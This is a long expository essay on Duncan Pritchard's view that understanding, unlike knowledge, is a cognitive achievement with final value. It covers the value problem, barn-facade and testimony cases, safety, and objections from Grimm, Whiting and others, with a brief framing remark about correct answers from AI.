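# Duncan Pritchard on understanding, knowledge and correct answers from AI

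## Why Pritchard denies that knowledge is an achievement

Duncan Pritchard is a philosopher of knowledge at the University of California, Irvine, where he directs the Center for Knowledge, Technology and Society. He argues that understanding why something is so is an achievement of the person who understands it, while a person can know something just because somebody else said so. He concludes that understanding is valuable for its own sake in a way that knowledge is not. This matters for anyone who gets a correct answer from an AI system without seeing why it is correct, but Pritchard reached his conclusion in a much older debate about what makes knowledge worth having.

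### The value problem

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks why knowledge should be better than a belief that is merely true. A traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there just as well as one who knows the way. Plato answered that knowledge is more stable than true belief. If the road seems at first to run in the wrong direction, a traveller who knows the way keeps going, but one who has only a true belief may lose confidence in it.

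The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* separates Socrates' question from two harder ones that epistemologists now ask. The first is why knowledge is better than every state that falls short of it, including true belief supported by good reasons. The second is why the difference is one of kind and not only of degree. If knowledge were just slightly higher on a scale, it would be odd for philosophers to have spent so long on that particular point.

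One natural answer to why knowledge is more valuable than mere true belief is that knowledge comes from a reliable source. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski objected that a good cup of coffee from a reliable machine is no better than an equally good cup from a machine that usually fails. Reliability has instrumental value, the value of a means to an end, so it adds nothing to a cup that is already good. Similarly, a reliable source seems to add no value to a belief that is already true.

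Final value, the value a thing has for its own sake, would help. It can depend on more than a thing's internal make-up. For example, people value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana for its own sake, and more than an exact replica, although the two dresses differ only in their history. So a true belief might be worth more because of how the believer came by it.

Pritchard (2009), in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, sorts the possible responses by how they treat the common conviction that knowledge has some special value of this sort. A validationist keeps the conviction and explains it. A revisionist rejects it but explains why it was so tempting, and a fatalist rejects it without explaining its appeal. Pritchard is a revisionist, and as Greco (2021) points out in *The value of knowledge*, anyone who calls the value of knowledge an illusion has to explain where the illusion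 comes from.

### The best case for the value of knowledge

Pritchard argues for revisionism by taking the validationist answer he considers strongest and looking for where it fails. That answer comes from robust virtue epistemology, the view of Ernest Sosa, John Greco and Zagzebski that a person knows something when they reach the truth because of their own cognitive ability.

1. An achievement is a success that comes about because of the agent's ability.
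2. Achievements have final value.
3. Knowledge is a cognitive achievement: the knower reaches the truth because of cognitive ability.
4. So knowledge has final value.

Robust virtue epistemology requires that a belief be true because of the believer's ability, which excludes some true beliefs that ability produces. Suppose a man looks into a field, mistakes a sheep-shaped object for a sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in the field. His belief is true, since a real sheep happens to be hidden behind the object. His eyesight produced the belief but does not explain why it is true. Examples with this structure are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Robust virtue epistemology needs no extra condition to handle this case. The man's ability does not explain his success, so he has no achievement and therefore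 no knowledge.

The view also seems to offer the difference in kind needed to solve the value problem. Lackey (2008) rejects the view in *Knowledge and credit* but illustrates its appeal well. When the basketball player Allen Iverson sinks a three-point shot, he does so through athletic ability. If Lackey sank one, it would be pure luck, and her basket would be worth less for that reason.

Some achievements are trivial or wicked, which may seem to count against the claim that achievements are valuable. Defenders of that claim can reply that even these have some value as achievements, which their other features outweigh, or that achievements are valuable by nature in the way pleasure is, although some pleasures are bad. Pritchard does not rest his case on this objection, though he later limits the claim to achievements that take unusual ability or overcome a real obstacle. He argues instead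 that knowledge is not a cognitive achievement.

### The archer and the barns

An archer shoots well, but a freak gust blows the arrow off course before a second gust blows it back and it hits the target. Her skill does not explain the hit, because luck came between her ability and her success. Pritchard calls this intervening luck. As in the sheep case, it prevents the success from being an achievement.

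In another version of the case, there is no wind and the arrow flies straight to the target. But every other target on the range has a force field that would have repelled the arrow, and the archer, who doesn't know this, happened to pick the only one without. She could very easily have failed. The luck is in her surroundings, though, not in the arrow's flight, and the hit still seems to be her own doing. So a success that depends on this kind of luck, called environmental luck, can still be an achievement.

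On the usual view, a true belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been false. In an example that Alvin Goldman published in 1976 and credited to Carl Ginet, Barney looks at a barn and believes that it is a barn. Unknown to him, most of the things that look like barns in that district are façades, though this one is real. Many philosophers say that Barney does not know it is a barn, since he could easily have been looking at a façade and believed the same. But like the archer who hits her target, he succeeds through his own ability, because he really does see a barn. On Pritchard's view, he therefore has a cognitive achievement without knowledge.

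This shows that achievement is not enough for knowledge, so people who fall short of knowledge can still have whatever value achievements have. That is already a problem for anyone who wants to explain why knowledge is better than everything short of it, but it does not refute the claim that all knowledge is achievement.

Greco's main reply is that abilities are relative to environments. According to a review of his book *Achieving Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he conceives of an intellectual ability as a fairly stable disposition to form mostly true beliefs in some environment. On this view, Barney has no such disposition among the façades, so he does not exercise the ability to spot barns and has no achievement.

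Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, grants that abilities are relative to environments, but only roughly. A pianist's ability doesn't require her to be able to play underwater, yet she uses the same ability outdoors on a sunny day as she does indoors. Pritchard then imagines her playing in a room surrounded by water, with walls that could give way at any moment. She could very easily be underwater, but she isn't, and she is plainly using her ordinary skill. Similarly, Barney could very easily be facing a façade, but he isn't. To deny him the ability, Greco has to count the whole district as his environment, and if environments are that broad, it is hard to see how the pianist keeps her ability.

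Greco can also concede that the archer's hit is an achievement and treat knowledge as a special kind of achievement that must meet a further demand. The purpose of the concept of knowledge would explain this demand. Edward Craig suggested that people need the concept to pick out good informants, and Greco has drawn on that story to support his view. Someone who spots a barn in façade country would fail the further demand, because they are a poor person to ask about barns there.

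Pritchard accepts the story but draws a different conclusion from it. A "reliable informant" may be someone with a reliable ability or someone whose information is safe to rely on, and a person can be one without being the other. He imagines a man who wrongly thinks he is clairvoyant and whose powerful wife fixes horse races so that his predictions come true. Anyone who knows about the wife can rely on the man's tips, although he has no ability to predict races. Pritchard argues that if the concept of knowledge grew out of the search for good informants, it should require both ability and protection from luck, as separate conditions. Even if Greco is right that knowledge is a special achievement, Barney still has an ordinary one, so the value of achievement as such cannot be what sets knowledge apart.

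A simpler way to resist the example is to say that Barney knows. Sosa holds that Barney has "animal" knowledge, roughly a true belief that is due to ability, but lacks "reflective" knowledge, which also requires a second-order competence. Ordinary opinion seems to support the view that Barney knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one study in which over 80 per cent of participants attributed knowledge in a case of this kind, and another in which most professional philosophers did. On this evidence, Pritchard is wrong to treat it as almost settled that Barney lacks knowledge.

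### Directions from a stranger

The other counterexample, from Lackey, is more damaging to robust virtue epistemology than the barn case. A man called Morris gets off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passerby, who has lived in the city all her life, correctly tells him that it is two blocks east of the station, and he believes her without hesitation. On most accounts of testimony, which is learning something from what another person says, Morris now knows where the tower is. But her experience of Chicago explains the truth of his belief far more than anything he did. Pritchard adapts the case, with a traveller called Jenny, and concludes that her knowledge is not a cognitive achievement, which is the conclusion robust virtue epistemology most needs to avoid.

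One response is to deny that Morris knows. Wayne Riggs, another defender of the achievement view, calls it terrible epistemic practice to believe whatever a random stranger says. Lackey answers that her Morris would not believe a passerby who was obviously drunk, or one who placed the tower in France. These modest checks are enough for knowledge, in her view, but they don't explain how he came to be right about the exact location.

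Greco prefers to say that Morris knows and deserves the credit, because he is a reliable receiver of testimony who can tell good sources from bad. Lackey asks how much discernment this requires. A liar may look just like an honest local. Airline passengers cannot tell whether the woman in the next seat is really a nurse called Amanda, and three-year-olds cannot tell reliable preschool teachers from unreliable ones. If knowledge by testimony required people to make such distinctions, they would know far less than they think they do.

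Greco suggests that Morris and the passerby may share the credit, just as a footballer who scores an easy goal after brilliant play by a team-mate has still achieved something. Pritchard thinks this comparison leaves out trust. Many successes depend on other people's skill without raising the problem. Someone who believes a city road sign depends on whoever put it up, but also has independent grounds for believing road signs, whereas Jenny mostly just takes a stranger's word.

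Lackey's deeper objection is that no single standard of credit gives the verdicts the achievement view needs, which are that Morris deserves credit and the barn-spotter does not. Her eyesight explains much of her success, while his choice of a sober adult explains very little of his, so any standard lenient enough to credit him will credit her too. Pritchard sees the same problem: the theory needs a stronger link between ability and success to handle the barn case, and a weaker one to handle the directions case. Greco later addressed the objection that no single relation can meet both demands in *A (Different) Virtue Epistemology* (2012), where he still holds that knowledge is a kind of success from ability.

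Sosa is better placed than Greco here, because he means something else by "because". Greco uses the word to pick out what best explains the success, while Sosa uses it to pick out a power that shows itself in the success. In Sosa's sense, a glass can break because it was fragile, even though it also broke because someone threw it on the floor. A power can show itself in a result without being the main explanation of it, and Sosa holds that partial credit is enough, as Kvanvig reports in *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology*. In *The Nature and Value of Knowledge*, a review of Pritchard's contribution to a 2010 book, Grimm objects that this less demanding reading does not have the same difficulty with testimony, and that Pritchard gives up on the distinctive value of knowledge "too quickly".

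Pritchard replies that it is far from clear why Jenny's success should count as a display of her powers in particular, and he notes that Sosa himself has to divide the credit between Jenny and her informant. Grimm still seems to be right that Jenny has an achievement, provided one also accepts that Barney knows. But if her success counts as an achievement, it is much harder to believe that achievements are always valuable for their own sake, because her part was to stop a plausible-looking adult and listen. The claim is easier to believe of successes that are mainly due to the agent's skill.

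Even if robust virtue epistemology fails, knowledge might still have special value. Pritchard thinks that no other principled defence of that value is available, but Carter, Jarvis and Rubin (2013), in *Knowledge*, argue that any account sensitive to Gettier cases can explain why knowledge is better than what falls short of it, without appealing to virtue. Since Pritchard rejects the common view that knowledge is valuable for its own sake, he also needs to explain why people hold it. His explanation is that they have in mind the many cases in which knowing is an achievement and forget the cases in which it isn't.

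### Pritchard's own account of knowledge

Pritchard defines knowledge by two conditions, one about luck and one about ability, rather than as an achievement. The luck condition, called safety, is that a person knows something only if their true belief could not easily have been false. How easily it could have been false depends on how much would have had to change, not on probability. A woman who works out from the odds that her lottery ticket has lost does not know that it has, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. If she reads the result in a good newspaper, she does know, even though a misprint may be more likely than a win.

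Whether a belief is safe also depends on the method used to form it. Someone who believes that 12 × 13 is 156 because a broken calculator says so has a belief that could never be false. The belief is still unsafe, because the same method could easily have produced a wrong answer.

Safety alone is not enough for knowledge. Pritchard imagines a man who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the room to match each random reading. His beliefs are safe because they always come out true, but his ability does not explain why they are true. Pritchard therefore defines knowledge as safe true belief that the person's relevant abilities produce, where the person deserves significant credit for the safe success. This is a weaker condition than requiring that the success be primarily to the person's credit. Jenny used some judgement about whom to ask and what to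 accept, and her belief is safe in a city where people give honest directions, so she knows. Barney uses more ability than she does, but he does not know because his belief is unsafe.

*Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard 2020) changes one part of this account by framing the anti-luck condition in terms of risk. A true belief is lucky if the believer could easily have failed to form one, whether by forming a false belief or none at all. Taken strictly, a condition that rules out luck would therefore count against a cautious person who nearly withheld judgement, though such caution is often a sign of knowledge. An assessment of risk starts by specifying the event to be avoided, here false belief, so nearly withholding judgement does not count against the person.

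## How understanding differs from knowledge and why it is held to be more valuable

Pritchard thinks understanding why something is so has the special value that people wrongly attribute to knowledge. He means grasping a particular explanation, such as why a house burned down, rather than understanding a whole subject such as quantum physics, which is called objectual understanding. In his view, a person can know what caused an event without understanding why it happened, and vice versa.

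### The house fire

Pritchard argues for this with several versions of one story. A woman comes home to find that her house has burned down, and she asks a man in a fire officer's uniform what happened. He is on his way to a fancy-dress party, but he tells her that faulty wiring caused the fire, which happens to be true. The woman now has a true belief and a good reason for holding it, but she neither knows nor understands why her house burned down, because his answer was right only by luck. This is intervening luck, as when one gust of wind blows an archer's arrow off course and another blows it back, so that hitting the target isn't due to the archer's skill.

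In the next version, she asks a real fire officer, who has found the cause. The other people nearby in uniform are wearing fancy dress and would have given her a false answer. Since she could so easily have asked one of them, Pritchard says she does not know the cause, just as Barney does not know that he is looking at a barn. But he thinks she does understand why the house burned down. She has all the true beliefs she needs, she got them from a genuine expert, and the explanation fits with what she already believes about wiring and fires.

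Finally, a parent who knows the cause tells a young child that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child has a reliable source and so knows the cause, but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard says the child does not understand why the house burned down.

| Who gives the answer | Knowledge | Understanding | Cognitive achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor who happens to be right | No | No | No |
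| A real officer among impostors | No | Yes | Yes |
| A parent, to a child who can't see how wiring starts fires | Yes | No | No |

Pritchard holds that the person in each of the three cases has either both understanding and achievement or neither, but that in the last two this doesn't match whether the person has knowledge. He explains this by saying that understanding is a kind of cognitive achievement. He later retold the story with a chemist who uses an instrument to find out what caused a reaction. If the instrument is broken and gives the right result by chance, she doesn't understand why the reaction took place. If it works properly but could very easily have malfunctioned, she does. This version is cleaner because there is no informant to share the credit for her success.

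### What understanding requires

These verdicts put Pritchard between two groups of philosophers. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader who picks up an accurate history of the Comanches when most of the books within reach are full of errors. He thinks the reader can understand why the Comanches dominated the southern plains without knowing it. For Kvanvig, the reader needs only true beliefs and a grasp of the connections, however they came by the beliefs. Zagzebski also places understanding within the mind, and holds that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. On the other side, the philosopher of science Peter Lipton describes understanding as "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Grimm (2006) defends a view of this kind against both Kvanvig and Zagzebski in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*

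Pritchard agrees with Kvanvig and Grimm that understanding requires truth. In Grimm's example, someone finds the refrigerator warm and unplugged, and concludes that it stopped working because it was unplugged. If a short circuit stopped it and somebody pulled out the plug afterwards for fear of fire, the person only thinks they understand why it stopped. The example is also a problem for Zagzebski, because nobody can find out by reflection alone what made a refrigerator stop. Grimm (2011) suggests in *The Value of Understanding* that people can tell by reflection at most that they have grasped a model that makes sense to them, which believers in astrology can also do.

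Pritchard keeps a weaker link between understanding and reflection. According to Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, he requires a person who understands to have good grounds that they can find by reflecting. Many philosophers do not require this for knowledge, so they can allow that a small child knows something on a parent's word without being able to say why the parent is reliable. But a person who understands why something happened grasps how the cause produced the effect, and Pritchard thinks they should be able to explain this if asked. Understanding therefore cannot be opaque to the person who has it, although a person can still be wrong about whether they understand.

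Grimm later questioned whether the child has knowledge without understanding. If the child has no idea how wiring could cause a fire, it isn't clear that he grasps the statement well enough to believe it, let alone know it. If he has some idea, he also has a little understanding. Similarly, Grimm thinks he understands why his eyes water when he chops onions, although a chemist who knows about the sulphur compounds understands it better.

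Pritchard gives the example of a scientist whose expert colleague tells her that oxygen caused a reaction. She knows enough chemistry to believe this, but if someone asked her how oxygen caused it, she could only refer them to her colleague. Pritchard accepts that understanding comes in degrees and that a rudimentary explanation can be enough for a little understanding, but he insists that merely naming the cause is not enough.

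Even if Pritchard is right about the scientist, understanding may still consist of knowledge. Paulina Sliwa and Christoph Kelp hold that how well a person understands something depends on how much they know about it and how well they connect what they know. *Is Understanding Reducible?* illustrates their view with another house fire. An electrician and a person who has only heard about the faulty wiring both know the cause, but the electrician understands the fire better because she also knows how wires become faulty and why houses burn. On this view, the child and the scientist need more knowledge. The paper rejects the view because a historian's understanding of why Rome fell will include many beliefs that are not secure enough to be knowledge. Pritchard needs the case of the real officer among the impostors because the child's case alone cannot show that understanding is something other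 than knowledge.

### Whether understanding can be lucky

Grimm argues that luck threatens understanding in the same way it threatens knowledge. In one of his examples, the CIA drugs a man called Albert, who hallucinates that his dog is knocking a vase off a table. By coincidence, this is actually happening in front of him. Albert has true beliefs about the vase, the dog and the connection between them, but he does not seem to understand why the vase fell. The example counts against Kvanvig, but Pritchard can accept it because the luck is intervening luck.

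Grimm's other example is harder for Pritchard. A blacksmith has a trick of heating his anvil until a chestnut on it is about to explode, and touching the chestnut with his hammer just then. One day he leaves the anvil cold, and the blow really does shatter the chestnut. A visitor called Becky sees this and concludes that the blow shattered it. She is right, but on almost any other day she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm thinks she doesn't understand why the chestnut shattered, just as Barney doesn't know that he sees a barn. But the luck is in her surroundings, so by Pritchard's standards she should understand.

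Grimm has a different reply to people who think that Becky or the woman with the burned house does understand. He says they should probably say she knows as well. He borrows a case from John Hawthorne in which six children each pick a book at random to look up the capital of Austria, and only one of the books has the right answer. When asked which child knows the capital, people tend to choose the one who read "Vienna". They are less willing to say so if that child has already believed twenty books full of falsehoods, and Grimm finds that they are then less willing to attribute understanding too. So he claims that judgements about knowledge and understanding change together.

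Both sides rely on reactions to invented cases, and this evidence does not favour Pritchard. Surveys suggest that most people think Barney knows he is looking at a barn. If they are right, the woman who asks the real officer presumably knows why her house burned down, and her case no longer shows that understanding differs from knowledge.

But the argument about value doesn't depend on this case. In *Seeing It for Oneself*, Pritchard (2016) sets aside the question of luck and treats understanding as a kind of knowledge, but still argues that it has special value. If understanding were a kind of knowledge that always involved an achievement, it could have a value that other knowledge lacks. Pritchard would lose only one of his reasons for thinking that understanding is an achievement.

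### The argument for final value

Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, quotes two definitions of achievement from Pritchard's 2010 book. On the weak definition, any success due to ability is an achievement. The strong definition also requires the person to overcome a significant obstacle or use a significant level of ability.

The weak definition is too weak because it includes successes that nobody would value for their own sake. In *Achievements, Luck and Value*, Pritchard (2010) gives the example of raising one's arm, which is normally a success due to ability but hardly an achievement. It could be one for someone who had badly hurt the arm in a car accident, because they would have an obstacle to overcome. But achievements don't always have to be difficult. Pritchard counts an easy winning shot by Rafael Nadal as an achievement because it is easy only as a result of Nadal's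 great skill. An intellectual equivalent of raising an arm would be looking out of the window late at night and coming to believe that it is dark.

With the strong definition in place, the argument is short:

1. Strong achievements have final value.
2. Understanding why something is so is always a strong cognitive achievement.
3. So understanding why something is so has final value.

To support the first premise, Pritchard imagines someone choosing between merely succeeding at a goal and succeeding in a way that counts as an achievement, where both options have the same practical advantages and disadvantages. He thinks the person would prefer the achievement and would be right to, which suggests that achievements are valuable not only as a means to something else. He also compares a life of real achievements with one that feels exactly the same from the inside but in which the successes are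 due to luck, the marriage rests on a lie that is never discovered, and colleagues cover up the person's failures at work. This comparison is less convincing because, unlike the first, it involves a lot of deception, which is bad whether or not achievements are good.

Some achievements are trivial, like counting the blades of grass on a lawn, and others are wicked, like Hitler's seizure of absolute power through political murders. Such cases need not refute this premise, but they limit what it can establish. Pritchard suggests that achievements might be valuable by nature in the way that tigers are fierce by nature. If so, some understanding may have no final value, just as some tigers are tame. If instead every achievement has some final value that other considerations can outweigh, the value of some understanding may still be very small.

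The argument also has to compare understanding with knowledge of the same matter. Grimm points out that it is far from obvious that understanding why a feather fell one way rather than another is worth more than knowing that God exists, if God does exist.

Pritchard supports the second premise by saying that people often have to work to piece an explanation together, as when they try to see why someone with a complicated personality acted in a certain way. Even when understanding comes easily, he thinks the person is using significant cognitive ability, like an expert who grasps a new explanation of some data almost at once. He can also point to the fire cases, where understanding and achievement go together.

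Whiting accepts Pritchard's verdicts on the officer and the child for the sake of argument but denies that they support the premise. Understanding may tolerate the same kind of luck as achievement without being an achievement. The child may fail to understand only because he lacks certain background beliefs. If he had them, he might understand the new information without any skill or effort.

### Slugs, spilt milk and tumble-dryers

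Whiting's counterexamples are deliberately ordinary. A gardener notices slugs eating his lettuces and, by a simple inference, understands why they are failing. A father understands why there is milk on the floor because he saw his son knock over the glass. Neither overcomes a significant obstacle or seems to use much ability.

Pritchard could say that both of them do use a significant level of ability, but Whiting presents him with a dilemma. If "significant" covers the ability to notice slugs on a lettuce, the strong definition hardly differs from the weak one, which Pritchard rejects. If it means something more demanding, people often understand things without using a significant level of ability.

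Whiting also doubts that great skill is enough for an achievement when there is no challenge. If Tiger Woods effortlessly sinks his hundredth long putt in a row, the run may be an achievement, but it is less clear that the last putt is one. If Whiting is right, even the expert's quick understanding would no longer count as an achievement.

Carter and Gordon explain why the expert's case does not generalise. A difficult golf shot is easy for Rory McIlroy only because he is exceptionally skilled, so someone who plays it must either struggle or be very good. Pritchard treats explanations the same way, but this works only if they are hard for a person of average ability to piece together. Some are, such as the explanation of why M-theory, a theory in physics, requires eleven dimensions. But almost anyone can work out that a tumble-dryer has stopped because somebody unplugged it.

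Pritchard could deny that such easy cases involve understanding. Carter and Gordon reply that people would then understand much less than they ordinarily think they do. Pritchard's answer to Grimm also makes this denial harder to defend, because he accepted there that a rudimentary explanation can be enough for a little understanding. A person who knows that tumble-dryers run on electricity has a rudimentary explanation of why an unplugged one has stopped. The second premise, as Pritchard stated it in 2010, therefore seems to be false.

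Carter and Gordon still think that some understanding has special value, and they trace that value to objectual understanding. They imagine a novice fire officer called Forrest, who isn't very bright but quickly spots faulty wiring because his training covered it in the first few days. Forrest and a leading scientist who has studied the wiring and the chemistry of the fire both understand why the house burned down, but Forrest can say little more than that faulty wiring causes fires. The scientist has what Carter and Gordon call rich objectual understanding, which is a grasp of a wide subject that lets a person fit in new information and answer many questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They argue that this understanding has final value and that the explanations it supports inherit that value.

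Their examples don't show that the value comes from this background rather than from achievement, because by their own account the cases of especially valuable understanding also involve strong achievements. A better test would be a case with only one of the two, such as that of a person who knows little about electrical engineering but spends days tracing an intermittent fault in a tumble-dryer. This person's success seems worth something for its own sake, which suggests that achievement adds value even without a rich background.

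By 2016, Pritchard wrote only that understanding "typically, if not universally," involves strong cognitive achievements. This wording is compatible with the slug and milk examples, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that understanding typically has final value. Some knowledge is a strong achievement too. Grimm contrasts a detective who comes to know who the murderer is after months of inquiry with someone who sees a knee hit an inkwell and understands why the ink spilled. If understanding is just a strong achievement more often than knowledge is, the difference between them starts to look like one of degree, not the difference in kind that Pritchard wanted.

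### Coming to understand and understanding

Whiting's last objection applies even if all understanding results from an achievement. Whether a success is an achievement depends on how it came about, so he thinks achievement can explain the value of coming to understand something but not the value of understanding it afterwards. Climbing Mount Everest is a great achievement, but sitting on the summit is not, even if climbing is the only way to get there. Someone might answer that understanding is more closely tied to the achievement than sitting on the summit is to the climb. Whiting replies that being the winner of a contest to make the largest rubber-band ball is tied just as closely to an achievement, but is merely the status of having once done something valuable.

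Winning a contest may be a poor comparison, since a winner doesn't have to do anything further to remain the winner. A person who understands why the house burned down has to keep grasping the explanation to go on understanding. So understanding might be a continuing success due to ability. But retaining a familiar explanation is usually easy, which makes it difficult to describe as a strong achievement. Whiting says his objection is not decisive, but it gives Pritchard reason to say what is valuable about understanding once the work of gaining it is over.

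Grimm's answer is that a person's mind reflects the structure of the world more deeply when they understand something than when they only know it. A student who accepts Newton's second law on a teacher's word has a true belief about force, mass and acceleration. A student who understands the law also grasps how a change in one of these quantities would change the others. This would make understanding better than the corresponding knowledge however the student came to it, even if it came easily. It also explains why understanding is so useful for predicting and controlling events. Grimm thinks it is more doubtful that people value understanding for its own sake than that they value it for its uses.

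Pritchard has another argument, which he calls more compelling than the one from achievement. Wanting to see for oneself why something is so expresses intellectual virtue, in particular intellectual autonomy, and he holds that such virtues have final value because they are part of a flourishing life. Both arguments are meant to show that understanding is valuable in general, not just from the standpoint of inquiry. He can therefore also accept veritism, the view that truth is the fundamental epistemic good, which Pritchard (2024) defends in *Understanding and veritism*. He argues there that the specifically epistemic value of understanding derives from its relation to truth, and that a person who cares about the truth in the right way will keep inquiring until they understand.

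## Whether understanding can be received from someone else

Pritchard imagines a woman who wonders why there are tides and why they are stronger at some times of year than at others. An expert tells her that the moon's gravity causes them, and that its pull varies with the moon's distance from the earth. She believes the expert, who is right, so she knows why there are tides. She has a rough idea of gravity as the thing that keeps people on the ground, but she can't see from this how something as far away as the moon could move the sea. Pritchard says she does not understand why there are tides, because she knows the cause without seeing how it produces the effect.

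Her rough idea of gravity matters to the example. Grimm doubted that the child in the house fire story knew enough about wiring to believe what his parent told him. Pritchard accepts that someone with no accurate idea of gravity might not really believe that the moon's gravity causes the tides. The woman knows enough to believe it, so she is a better example of knowledge without understanding than the child is, although Grimm could still say that she understands a little.

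### When an inquiry may stop

Some philosophers, including Christoph Kelp, hold that an inquiry may properly end once the inquirer knows the answer. Alan Millar adds that the inquirer must also know how they know it. Requiring knowledge explains why a lucky answer is not enough. Suppose someone checks tomorrow's weather on a usually reliable website, but a fault has made the site post random forecasts that day, and the one they read happens to be true. They have a true belief and a good reason for it, but most people would say they haven't found out what they wanted to know.

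Pritchard agrees that an inquirer needs at least knowledge, but he uses the tides example to argue that knowledge is sometimes not enough. The woman would naturally go on asking questions, and he thinks she ought to. She meets Millar's extra condition, since she can say exactly how she knows (an expert told her), but she can still be puzzled. In Pritchard's view, a person who was generally content to stop there would lack intellectual virtue.

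He does not think every inquiry requires understanding, though. A police constable has to find out whether an animal in a zoo is a zebra or a cleverly disguised mule. If an independent informant she trusts tells her it is a zebra, she can usually close the case, because nobody asked her to explain anything. Pritchard concludes that an inquiry always requires knowledge, but requires understanding only when its purpose is to find an explanation.

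This depends on what the inquirer wants and how they word the question. A woman filling in an insurance form who asks why her house burned down needs only the name of the cause. If she asks because she is about to rebuild, she may need to see how the wiring started the fire. Pritchard can accept this, since he lets the inquirer judge what each inquiry demands. But it means that the only reason the woman who asks about the tides should continue is her curiosity about how the moon affects the sea.

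Pritchard thinks even the constable would be remiss to rely on her informant if she could easily inspect the animal and the disguise would be easy to spot up close. He would also think less of a scientist who helped to search for the Higgs boson but preferred to hear about the results when she could easily have watched the experiment. He describes both looking at the zebra and grasping an explanation as "seeing it for oneself", and he thinks a virtuous inquirer wants to do this unless doing so is too burdensome. The constable is a weak example because checking evidence is part of her job. The scientist is a better example, but people may think less of her mainly because she seems uninterested in her own work.

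### Credit for someone else's discovery

If the woman keeps questioning the expert until she understands the tides, she will owe most of what she has learned to the expert. This is a problem for Pritchard's argument that understanding is valuable because it is always an achievement.

Grimm uses Pritchard's own example of a house fire to raise the problem. The owner understands why her house burned down because a fire chief has told her the cause. Grimm agrees that she had to grasp the explanation herself. But she would have grasped it just as readily if the chief had wrongly blamed a stray cigarette. She grasped a true explanation because the chief sifted through the ashes and had years of experience with fires, so most of the credit for reaching the truth is his.

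Pritchard can't easily dismiss this, because he used the same reasoning to show that knowledge is not always an achievement. He argued that Jenny, the traveller who asks a stranger for directions, gains knowledge without a cognitive achievement, since the stranger deserves most of the credit for her being right. If Jenny's knowledge is not an achievement for that reason, the house owner's understanding should not be one either. Grimm concludes that knowledge and understanding are almost alike in value, because either can be an achievement unless the credit belongs mainly to someone or something else.

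In a simpler example from Whiting, a boy comes in from the garden and tells his father that the lettuces are failing because slugs are eating them. The father immediately understands why they are failing, but he is right mainly because of his son's abilities, not his own. His understanding therefore isn't an achievement even in the weak sense that Pritchard considers too undemanding. This makes the case a bigger problem for Pritchard than that of the gardener who notices the slugs himself, since the gardener's success at least comes from his own ability, even if it takes very little.

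Pritchard's later, weaker claim about understanding and achievement allows for exceptions. But people get many of their explanations from parents, teachers, doctors and books. If Grimm and Whiting are right about who deserves the credit, these cases may be too common to count as exceptions.

One could reply that the father does use his own abilities, because he has to follow what his son says and recognise him as a reliable informant. Whiting points out that Pritchard has already rejected this defence in the case of knowledge, saying that anyone who adopts it faces "a tough uphill struggle". In Pritchard's example, a novice archer hits the target while a skilled archer steadies his arm and helps him aim. The novice contributes something, but the hit is not his achievement.

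Perhaps the hit is a joint achievement of the two archers, and the father and son have a joint achievement too. It would still have final value, however many people shared it. Whiting accepts that people sometimes work out an explanation together, but the son understood why the lettuces were failing before he spoke to his father, who simply used what his son had found out. If the father's understanding is instead treated as a separate success to which both of them contributed, then Jenny and the stranger also share an achievement, and Pritchard loses his reason for denying that her knowledge is an achievement.

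Pritchard could instead say that the achievement lies in fitting the information together. Whiting rules this out in his example by stipulating that the son has already fitted it together. Grimm objects to the reply in general, because conspiracy theorists and fundamentalists also make sense of things and so would have cognitive achievements too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* makes the related point that a conspiracy theorist with a coherent but false picture has something that a would-be conspiracy theorist lacks if he can't make the pieces fit.

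Pritchard can reply to Grimm that conspiracy theorists have no cognitive achievement because they haven't reached the truth. But if reaching the truth is part of the achievement, he has to explain why the owner deserves credit for it rather than the fire chief. If it isn't, he has no reason to exclude the conspiracy theorists.

He would do better to compare the owner with the child, who hears the same answer from an equally reliable source but doesn't understand it. The informants explain why both have the right answer, but only the owner understands it, because of what she already knows and can do with what she hears. A case that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Lackey also suggests that speakers don't simply hand over understanding. A creationist teacher called Stella teaches evolution well without believing it. Her pupils may come to understand evolution even if her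 lack of the necessary beliefs means that she has no understanding of it to pass on.

This reply gives the listener some credit, but it doesn't show that received understanding is always a strong achievement. To understand his son's explanation, the father only has to know that slugs eat leaves and that this is bad for lettuces. Following even a very good explanation of the tides takes more ability. So the achievement argument can still apply to explanations that are hard to follow, but not to most simple everyday ones.

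In *Knowledge and understanding* (2014), Pritchard continued to treat understanding as a cognitive achievement. He was replying to a different proposal by Grimm, that understanding is a special kind of knowledge of causes that doesn't consist in knowing that certain statements are true. Even if Pritchard is right to reject that proposal, the owner of the house still depends on the fire chief for the truth of her explanation.

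### Intellectual autonomy

Pritchard's argument from virtue is less vulnerable to this objection, because it does not require a person to deserve credit for finding the explanation. It relies on intellectual autonomy, which Pritchard describes as both a good and a virtue. The good is being self-reliant in one's thinking and taking ownership of one's beliefs and the grounds for them. The virtue is the set of character traits that lead a person to pursue this good. He thinks both have final value.

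Pritchard doesn't think autonomy requires people to avoid relying on others. He rejects the connection some philosophers make between autonomy and reductionism about testimony, the view that a person should believe what someone says only with independent evidence for it, such as experience of the speaker's reliability. The woman can know from the expert that the moon causes the tides even if she has little independent evidence that he is reliable. She lacks autonomy on this question only because she doesn't yet understand the answer.

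She also doesn't have to work out the rest by herself. People in her position normally ask the expert more questions, and Pritchard thinks this is compatible with autonomy. She may depend heavily on the expert to reach an understanding, but she can then explain the tides in her own words and take responsibility for what she believes about them. Similarly, someone whose friend shows them where to look for a bird still sees it for themselves.

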